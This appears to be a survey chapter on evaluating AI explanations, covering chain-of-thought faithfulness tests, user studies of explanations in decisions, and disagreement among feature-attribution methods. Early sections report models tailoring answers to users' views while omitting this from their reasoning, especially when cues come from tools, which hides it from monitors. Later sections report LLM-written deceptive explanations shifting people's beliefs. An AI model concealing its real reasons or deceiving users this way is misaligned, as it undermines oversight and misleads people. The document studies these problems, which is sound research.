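Turpin and colleagues popularised this kind of test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and found that models interpreted the evidence selectively to justify a conclusion that seemed fixed in advance. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, applied hint tests to models trained to reason at length before answering.

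The underlying criterion is that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor influenced the decision. An explanation can fail by omitting a factor that mattered or by citing one that didn't. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model during training when its explanations meet this criterion.

Where a cue appears also seems to affect whether a model mentions it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. This evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

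Among answers that matched the user's views, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between user messages and tools ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The share of all answers that matched the user's views without a recorded decision to tailor them was also higher with tools. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this second gap by at most 0.07.

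These rates may overstate the amount of concealment. Every scenario appeared with two opposing views, so a model that ignored the cue could still match the user's view about half the time, and the actual match rate was between 43% and 58% in every condition. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model took no firm position without a cue. Even so, some answers probably matched the user's view by chance, and in those cases the model had no tailoring to report.

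An explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that, for some models, at least half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test passed another test of faithfulness. An incomplete explanation is still a serious problem if it omits the factor that a monitor needs to know about.

Mayne and colleagues object instead that stronger models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves the test with little to measure. Tests that look for contradictions have a similar problem. Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", and looked for reasoning that justified incompatible answers. According to a summary by MATS, a research training programme, the rates for four models, all now old, were 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5,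 but only 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning.

A model that does well on hint tests may still give unfaithful explanations elsewhere. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their answers to related questions. When the related question was the same question without a planted cue, a score that balances missed cues against false alarms rose by 35 points. When it was a more general variation, such as asking for the least instead of the most, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points, though the two scores are not directly comparable. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one.

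### Editing the chain of thought

If a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, changing the content of that reasoning should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by editing the reasoning in four ways. They paraphrased it, replaced it with filler tokens, cut it short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. The first two edits also featured in the earlier benchmark of metrics. If the chain of thought is faithful, the answer should stay the same after a paraphrase and change after the other three edits.

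Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, showed how a model can learn to ignore its own reasoning. They trained small networks on sums with one written step, using arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. One example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The researchers corrupted some training examples by putting a random number in the written step while leaving the final answer unchanged. After training, they altered the written step and checked whether the answer changed. If they changed 18 to 40, a network that used the step would answer 21, while a network that worked directly from the question would still answer 96.

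Networks trained on data with few errors followed the altered step. Once the share of corrupted steps in the training data passed a threshold, the networks' answers barely responded to changes in the step. Above that threshold, the question predicted the answer better than the written step did, so the networks learned to ignore the step while still writing one. These networks are tiny compared with commercial models, but the experiment shows that unfaithful reasoning can arise from ordinary training on imperfect text, without any incentive to deceive.

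An unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. If a chain of thought gives both late payments and high debt as reasons for a refusal, deleting the sentence about late payments should leave the refusal in place. A model may also correct an inserted mistake and so give the same answer.

*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) proposes changing the model's weights instead of its written reasoning, because information deleted from the text may still be stored in the weights. The method takes one reasoning step, adjusts the weights so that the model unlearns the step's content, and reruns the question. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that information.

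Unlearning can damage other abilities too. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues had models unlearn irrelevant knowledge or text with its words shuffled. These control tasks also produced substantial faithfulness scores, so a changed answer may reflect general damage rather than the loss of the particular reasoning step.

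None of these properties can be inferred from whether the answer is correct. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much a model's steps and answer depended on earlier text that its reasoning did not present as support. This hidden dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to correctness.

### Does training for one metric improve the others?

If these metrics measured the same thing, training a model to do well on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a framework called FaithMATE:

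1. Sample several chains of thought for each question.
2. Score them with one metric.
3. Train the model to favour the highest-scoring chain, in some runs by also contrasting it with the lowest-scoring one.
4. Measure the trained model on the other metrics.

The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on science and one on logic. The six metrics were the four kinds of edit, the unlearning test and CC-SHAP, which also appeared in the earlier benchmark of metrics based on edited facts.

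| Metric used in training | Metrics used for comparison | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of edit | The other three kinds of edit | 96 of 144 |
| One kind of edit | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | The four kinds of edit and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

Improving a model's score on one edit metric also improved its score on another in only two-thirds of cases, when about half would improve by chance if the metrics were unrelated. In the clearest conflict, training a model to react to inserted mistakes worsened its paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the model also became more sensitive to harmless changes in wording.

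Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the training target most likely to bring broad improvement. Their counts support this but omit five cases from one training run on the logic questions. Even if all five had failed, unlearning would have improved the other metrics in 78% of cases. But the gains were small, averaging 0.013 or 0.020 depending on the training method, on metrics that mostly range from −1 to 1. Accuracy on the questions generally stayed the same or rose.

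The results show which scores change together, but Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the metrics is valid. The control tasks that Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran give reason for particular caution about unlearning, because a metric that also responds to irrelevant damage could be a good training target without measuring faithfulness well. A developer who reports better faithfulness after training should therefore name the metric used in training and give results on others, including at least one that works differently.

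## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

Someone who can predict exactly what a model will do may still make bad decisions with its help. A loan officer, for example, has to make the right decision about each applicant even when the model recommends the wrong one. An explanation is effective if people make better decisions with the model's advice and the explanation than with the same advice alone.

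An explanation's effectiveness is separate from its fidelity. Suppose the bank's records wrongly list late payments for an applicant who has always paid on time and has little debt. If the model refuses the loan because of that entry, "late payments" is a faithful explanation. It is effective if it prompts the officer to check the entry, but not if the officer simply accepts it as a good reason. An unfaithful explanation can also be effective. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, which could help people spot its errors.

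Trust and satisfaction are easier to measure than the quality of people's decisions, but they can be low even when people decide well. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how closely they resemble real use:

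- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task with the system's help.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without expertise, do a simplified version of the task.
- **Functionally-grounded:** researchers calculate a score that stands in for the quality of the explanation, without any human participants.

*Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) suggests evaluating a diagnostic system at the first level by asking doctors to make diagnoses with it and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline. Deletion curves, infidelity and most other fidelity tests belong to the third level. These tests take few resources to run, but Doshi-Velez and Kim, as quoted in *Explanation from Specification* (2020), consider this level most appropriate for kinds of model that researchers have already validated, and think the main difficulty is choosing a score. Colin and colleagues had this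 difficulty when their removal scores failed to predict which heat maps would help people.

### What a sound experiment needs

A study of whether explanations improve decisions needs a control group that receives the AI's advice without an explanation. If researchers instead compare people who get both with people who get neither, they can't tell whether any improvement came from the advice or the explanation.

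Some of the AI's advice must also be wrong. The classifier in Baer and colleagues' experiment never made a mistake, so they could measure understanding but not whether people caught errors. The AI should not be much more accurate than the participants, because then they could improve by accepting all of its advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues made their simulated AI right 80% of the time because people working alone had scored 83.5% in pilot studies.

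Researchers need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Overreliance is the percentage of wrong advice that people accept, and underreliance is the percentage of right advice that they reject. Error recovery requires people to reject a wrong answer and also find the right one, so it is a stricter test than avoiding overreliance. In a puzzle with eight possible answers, someone can easily reject the wrong answer they were given and then choose another wrong one.

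People who agree with an AI may have reached the same answer alone, so agreement doesn't prove that the AI influenced them. One way to check is to record their answers before they see the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and got 36.0% right. They then saw a language model's advice, which the researchers had made wrong half the time, and their accuracy rose to 46.1%. It would have reached 62.1% if they had ended up with the right answer whenever either their first answer or the model's advice was right. However, answering first may make people attached to their answer, so that they ignore advice they would otherwise have taken.

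Studies should also measure people's confidence separately. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tests reliance, accuracy, and whether people are more confident when they are right.

### How accuracy can rise while people miss more errors

Suppose an AI advises people on 100 two-choice questions and is right on 80. Without explanations, people accept 70% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. The table compares two explanations that raise people's accuracy by the same amount.

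| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 14 | 62% |
| Explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 72 | 18 | 74% |
| Explanation that helps people tell right from wrong | 64 | 10 | 74% |

In the middle row, people accept 90% of all advice. Their accuracy rises by 12 percentage points, but they miss 18 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 14. If their job is to catch those errors, the explanation has made them worse at it.

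More generally, let p be the probability that the AI is right, a the share of right advice that people accept, and b the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

If an explanation raises both a and b by d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d. This change is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time, so even an explanation with no useful content can raise accuracy if it is persuasive. In the example, accepting all of the AI's advice would give 80% accuracy, more than either explanation achieves. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is effective unless the researchers also report how often people accepted wrong advice.

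### When the advice is wrong

In a randomised experiment that ended in January 2023, 457 clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw some cases with predictions from a standard model and others with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

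| Change in accuracy from working without AI | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The explanations may have undone more than half of the damage or made it slightly worse, so they were not a dependable safeguard.

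Written explanations can make people follow AI recommendations more often without improving their decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article in the technology publication iStart, describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a social innovation competition run by MIT Solve. A language model's recommendations improved the evaluators' decisions when given without reasons. When the same recommendations included a written explanation, evaluators followed them more often, but decision quality did not improve. This result is worse than the one in the middle row of the earlier table, where greater compliance raised accuracy.

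A language model can also generate explanations meant to support a false answer. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) collected 11,780 observations from 589 people who judged news headlines with an AI's help. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones significantly more than a wrong label alone. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations.

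People found deceptive explanations less credible when the logic was invalid, which made the deception less effective. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise invalid arguments would help protect them. That seems right, but a deceptive argument can also be valid and start from a false premise. Readers usually need outside knowledge to notice a false premise, whereas they can notice a bad inference from the text alone.

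### When the advice is right but the explanation is wrong

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether wrong explanations do lasting harm even when the advice is right. They asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six photographs alone, then 12 with their group's assigned support, then six more alone. The AI's advice was always right, but its wrong explanations described features of another style, for example by attributing a Georgian classification to strong vertical lines and geometric forms.

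| Support during the middle task | Accuracy before | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 51.7% | 88% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and right explanations | 58.8% | 92% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 52.1% | 86% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues report a "misinformation effect", in which wrong explanations damage people's later ability to do the task and explain it. The evidence that they damage people's ability to do the task is weak. People who had seen wrong explanations later scored 9.2 points lower than people who had seen right ones, but this was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.085), and 6.7 points of the gap existed before anyone received help. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points in the group with wrong explanations and by 13.7 in each of the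 other two groups that received advice.

The evidence on reasoning is somewhat better. After the task, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions. Those who had seen wrong explanations scored significantly lower than those who had seen only advice (p = 0.046), but not significantly lower than those who had seen right explanations or had no support. Wrong explanations may therefore have reduced what people learned from right answers.

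These explanations were wrong about architecture. The researchers had instructed the language model to write reasons that did not match its answer, but they did not test how the model recognised the buildings. Their experiment therefore shows how false reasons affect people's knowledge of a task, rather than how unfaithful reasons affect their knowledge of a model.

Wrong explanations can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Explanations considered harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and simulated advice from ChatGPT. The advice was right on 13 puzzles, but the explanation was irrelevant to the solution for six of those. In one puzzle, the AI correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out, but said the other words were colours when they were names of flowers.

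The students were significantly less accurate when correct advice came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one, and the difference was larger for weaker students. Their confidence did not differ significantly, so they seem not to have noticed that the explanations were misleading. But the sample was small, and the two kinds of explanation accompanied different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty.

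### Bogus explanations

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested what they call bogus explanations, which had no connection to any model. Their 80 participants listened to clips of old Eurovision songs, guessed whether each song had come first or last, and then saw the predictions of a supposed AI. The predictions were right only half the time. For one group, ChatGPT had written a reason for each prediction, based on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

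Seven of the 40 people given explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without explanations. If people fell for any fluent explanation, more people should have switched in the group with explanations. That group did report more trust in the AI, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for the other group.

Neither difference was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations also happened to do better before seeing the AI's answers (70% correct, compared with 63%), so they had less reason to switch. The experiment is a counterexample to the idea that bogus explanations always persuade people, but it is not good evidence that they make people more careful. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about, and no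 participant pointed this out.

### The same support on different tasks

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that written explanations had very different effects on visual puzzles (grids of shapes with one panel missing) and verbal puzzles (LSAT questions).

In the first of their three studies, 27 students answered each visual puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

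The other two studies gave separate groups of 20 students different kinds of support on ten questions each, of which the AI got six right and four wrong. The table includes the written explanations and, as an alternative, the probabilities the AI assigned to each possible answer.

| Task and support | Agreed with right advice | Recovered from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, with written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
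| Visual, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, with written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, written explanations seem to have hidden the AI's errors. Students recovered from only 13 of 80 wrong answers when they saw explanations, compared with 30 of 80 when they saw probabilities. But the differences in recovery among the four kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, so one model's errors may have been easier to spot. Cohen and colleagues therefore report only that no kind of support did significantly better than the bare answer.

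On the LSAT questions, written explanations helped students accept the AI's advice more often when it was right and correct it more often when it was wrong. The students who saw these explanations were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. Even so, they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

One likely reason for the contrast is that an LSAT question and its explanation are both verbal arguments, so a reader can compare them directly, whereas a reader has to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Another is that probabilities were less useful on the LSAT because the AI was often very confident in its wrong answers. Both reasons are plausible, but the two tasks also used different models and explanations, so the studies can't isolate the cause.

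The LSAT result may not hold for other explanations of similar questions. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten LSAT-style problems and found that adding a summary of the AI's reasoning did not improve performance over showing its answer alone. Their study was much larger than the earlier one, which is a reason not to assume that explanations reliably help with language tasks.

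### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide how much effort to put into checking an AI, and that many explanations fail because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. For example, someone who has to read a passage to verify an explanation about it saves little effort compared with answering the question themselves.

"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five studies in which 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and some people also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Checking the highlighted route for walls is much easier than solving a large maze.

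The highlighted route did not reduce overreliance on the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, and did not clearly reduce it on the medium ones. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. A written route ("left, up, right, up…") contained the same information but was hard to follow, and people who received it overrelied about as much as people who received no explanation.

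Two further results support the idea that effort matters. When the researchers coloured the rest of the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus than when it earned one cent.

This is strong evidence that overreliance isn't inevitable, but a maze is an unusually favourable case. If the AI's route stays within the corridors, the exit is right, and if it goes through a wall, the AI has made a mistake. Feature scores don't show whether the AI's answer is right. If a loan officer sees scores of 1/2 for late payments and 1/2 for high debt, the scores can be perfectly faithful to the model whether or not the applicant would repay the loan.

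Fidelity also played no part in the result, because the AI was simulated and no model had computed the routes that people checked. An explanation that lets someone verify an answer can be effective even if the model found the answer in a completely different way.

### Experts who can check the reasoning

Specialists may be able to check explanations that other people have to trust. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. Some worked alone. The others received one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis in its standard form, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

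Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard output. Some of the 7.2-point difference may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave its standard output. If every radiologist had copied GPT-4, that one extra correct answer would have produced a difference of 5 points. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over the standard output was 7.0 points and no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

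The ranked list did not help, although doctors routinely work with such lists. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news report on the study, the list increased the risk that radiologists would follow wrong suggestions. The list's top suggestion was right in only 65% of cases, so the explanation format and the quality of the advice again changed together.

### When a flawed explanation is a useful warning

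Most of these results can be explained by how often the advice is wrong when its explanation looks flawed. Suppose the AI is again right on 80 of 100 two-answer questions, and someone with no other way to judge it rejects its answer whenever the explanation looks flawed. If half of the 20 wrong answers have visibly flawed explanations, this person catches 10 errors. But if 15% of the 80 right answers also have visibly flawed explanations, the person rejects 12 right answers, and accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

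If an AI is right with probability p, people who reject answers with visibly flawed explanations will do better than people who accept every answer only if those flaws are more than p / (1 − p) times as common with wrong answers as with right ones. That ratio is 4 for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. The more accurate the AI, the better its explanations must separate right answers from wrong ones, or people will do better by ignoring them. With more than two possible answers, the ratio has to be higher, because people who reject a wrong answer still have to find the right one.

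The highlighted mazes easily meet this condition, since every wrong suggestion crossed a wall and no right one did. Cabitza and colleagues did the opposite by attaching misleading explanations to right answers. The deceptive headline explanations were dangerous because wrong answers could come with reasons that looked sound. The bogus Eurovision explanations could not help because their content was unrelated to whether the prediction was right.

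People also have to be able to see the flaw and think that looking for it is worth the effort. Anyone can easily spot a flaw in a highlighted route. A radiologist may be able to assess a chain of medical reasoning, but someone who has just learned what Art Deco means may not notice that an explanation describes the wrong style. If checking an explanation takes longer than doing the task, even an expert has little reason to use it. People may also overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) found that people judging loan applications overrelied on the AI whether they used a dashboard of explanations or a chat assistant, and suggest that this overestimation, known as the illusion of explanatory depth, may be a cause.

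A more faithful explanation can be a less reliable warning that a label is wrong. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful heat map highlights the snow whether the model's label is right or wrong. Someone sorting photographs who distrusts these heat maps will reject many correct labels. But an engineer deciding whether to use the model in a place without snow needs them, because its correct labels on the test set would otherwise make it seem ready.

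## Why explanation methods disagree

The tests so far apply to one explanation at a time, but people often run several methods on the same output and get conflicting results. For the refused applicant, high debt scored 0, 1/2 or 1/12 depending on the calculation. Two explanations of one output disagree if their top features differ, they rank the features differently, or they give a feature opposite signs.

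*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) draws these criteria from interviews with 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all the interviewees thought that score sizes from different methods are not comparable, so the paper's six measures use only the features' identity, order and sign.

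Suppose a larger loan model also uses income and age, and two methods explain one refusal. One gives debt 0.5, late payments 0.3, income −0.2 and age 0.1. The other gives debt 0.4, income 0.3, late payments 0.2 and age −0.1. The top four rows of the table compare the three highest-ranked features, and the bottom two rows compare all four.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features on both lists | 3/3 |
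| Rank agreement | Features on both lists in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features on both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features on both lists with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 5/6 |

A report that two methods "mostly agree" therefore means little unless it names the measure.

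### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to eight models and four datasets of criminal risk scores, German credit applications, news articles and photographs. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model), gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

For a neural network trained on the risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but it compared the top five of only seven features, so two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same large regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad,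 which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The researchers also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

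The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or showed no idea how to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from only the 14 people who said they had encountered the problem at work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. The figure is reasonable evidence that no standard practice existed in 2022, but a poor estimate of how common each approach was.

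*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, also found disagreement. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, though two random top-ten lists from the 17 features would share about six. The two methods agreed much less on the order. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

Choices made before running an explanation method can also change its results. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept a classifier fixed but sorted one continuous feature into bins before explaining its predictions. In 45–94% of cases, depending on the condition, the SHAP scores changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. The feature rankings hardly changed, so most of Krishna and colleagues' measures would have missed the difference.

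A different kind of disagreement arises when one method explains two models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP scores for models that made the same prediction, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the 93,510 comparisons, the models differed on at least one of the top three features. Both explanations can be right, because two models can reach the same prediction from different features.

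### Baselines, neighbourhoods and questions

In the loan model, correct calculations can conflict. For an applicant whose only problem is high debt, the Shapley values are 0 for late payments and 1 for high debt if the baseline is someone with no problems. If the baseline is someone who has only late payments, the values are −1/2 and 1/2, because not having late payments now counts in the applicant's favour. Sarpong and Commey note that changing the baseline for integrated gradients from zeros to average values can change the sign of most features' attributions.

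Methods also differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, called the neighbourhood. One-at-a-time removal uses only inputs with a single feature missing, while LIME also uses inputs with several missing, so the two methods score the first applicant's problems differently.

Other disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. Baseline Shapley values measure what the model does with each feature, while values from conditional averages also reflect what each feature reveals about the others, so only they give credit to the postcode flag. *GRANITE* (2026) bases its definition of disagreement on these distinctions, counting only differences caused by how methods fill in missing features or handle interactions between features.

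### No method is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all do a version of what LIME does, which is to fit a linear model to the original model over some neighbourhood. They differ in the neighbourhood they use and in whether the linear model has to match the original's outputs or its slopes. The table shows six of the eight methods.

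| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Extremely close to the original | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The original plus random noise | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | On a line from the baseline to the original | Slopes |
| One-at-a-time removal | One feature removed | Outputs |
| LIME | Random features removed, with closer inputs counting more | Outputs |
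| KernelSHAP | Random features removed, with weights from Shapley's formula | Outputs |

Han and colleagues then proved a "no free lunch" theorem. If the original model is not linear, any explanation that fits it well in one neighbourhood fits it badly in at least one other.

We can check this on the loan model by ignoring the postcode flag, which leaves four possible applicants. The model outputs 1 for the three who have at least one problem and 0 for the one who has none. A linear model that outputs 1 for the first three must also output 1 for the fourth, because removing either problem from the applicant who has both doesn't change the output, and a linear model adds the two effects. It is therefore wrong when we remove both problems. The baseline Shapley values correctly predict the output when we remove both, but they predict that removing one would lower it to 1/2, when it stays at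 1.

The same theorem makes it hard to settle disagreements with a removal test, because the test also depends on a choice of neighbourhood. On a neural network that predicted life expectancy, Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked as least important and checked how little the output moved. SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when the researchers added noise to those features, while LIME, KernelSHAP, one-at-a-time removal and integrated gradients did best when they set the features to zero.

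### An impossibility theorem

Even when only one method is used, its explanation may not answer the user's question. Suppose the bank's rule refused only applicants with both late payments and high debt. The refused applicant's baseline Shapley values would be 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the same as under the real rule. Clearing the debt would get the applicant a loan under this rule but not under the real one, so the applicant can't tell from the scores whether to clear it.

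Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem has three main premises:

- **The class of possible models is rich.** It includes models that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.
- **The attribution method is complete and linear.** Complete, as before, means that the scores add up to the difference from the baseline's output. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
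- **The question is about how the output responds to changes in a feature near the input.** An example is whether a bit more debt would raise or lower the risk of refusal.

The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the range that the question covers, as it normally does.

Suppose someone answers such a yes-or-no question from the scores alone. Let s be the probability of a correct "yes" that they can guarantee for every model where the answer is yes, and t the same for a correct "no". The theorem states that

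s + t ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives s = t = 1/2, and always answering "yes" gives s = 1 and t = 0. In both cases s + t = 1, so no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input. The three models in the table each compute a refusal score from an applicant's debt. The applicant owes £5,000, and the baseline is no debt.

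| Model | No debt | £4,000 | £5,000 | £6,000 | Attribution to debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Rises, then falls | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Dips, then rises | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0 |

With only one feature, completeness means the attribution must equal the output at £5,000 minus the output at no debt. The top two models therefore get the same attribution, although borrowing another £1,000 makes refusal more likely under one and less likely under the other. The top and bottom models behave identically between £4,000 and £6,000 but get different attributions. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a feature that acts on its own must get the same score as it would in a one-feature model.

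The theorem is about what a single set of scores can reveal. Sarpong and Commey read it instead as showing that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. In this table, every complete method would give the same attributions, but that agreement would not help the applicant.

### Objections to the premises

One objection is that trained models are not arbitrary. Someone who knew the debt model was a straight line could divide 0.40 by 5 and correctly conclude that each extra £1,000 adds 0.08. The theorem also concerns guarantees that hold for every model in the class, so the scores could still be useful for most real models.

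Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on neural networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved each feature by up to 10% of its range and asked whether the output was sensitive to the feature, and whether the output was higher when the feature went up or when it went down. Answers based on SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. This is good evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived models, although the tabular networks were small and the image tests treated single pixels as features.

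Another response is to give up completeness or linearity. For example, a gradient isn't complete and doesn't depend on a baseline, but it correctly shows how the output responds to a small enough change. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than SHAP in the tabular experiments, but on images all the methods did about as well as guessing.

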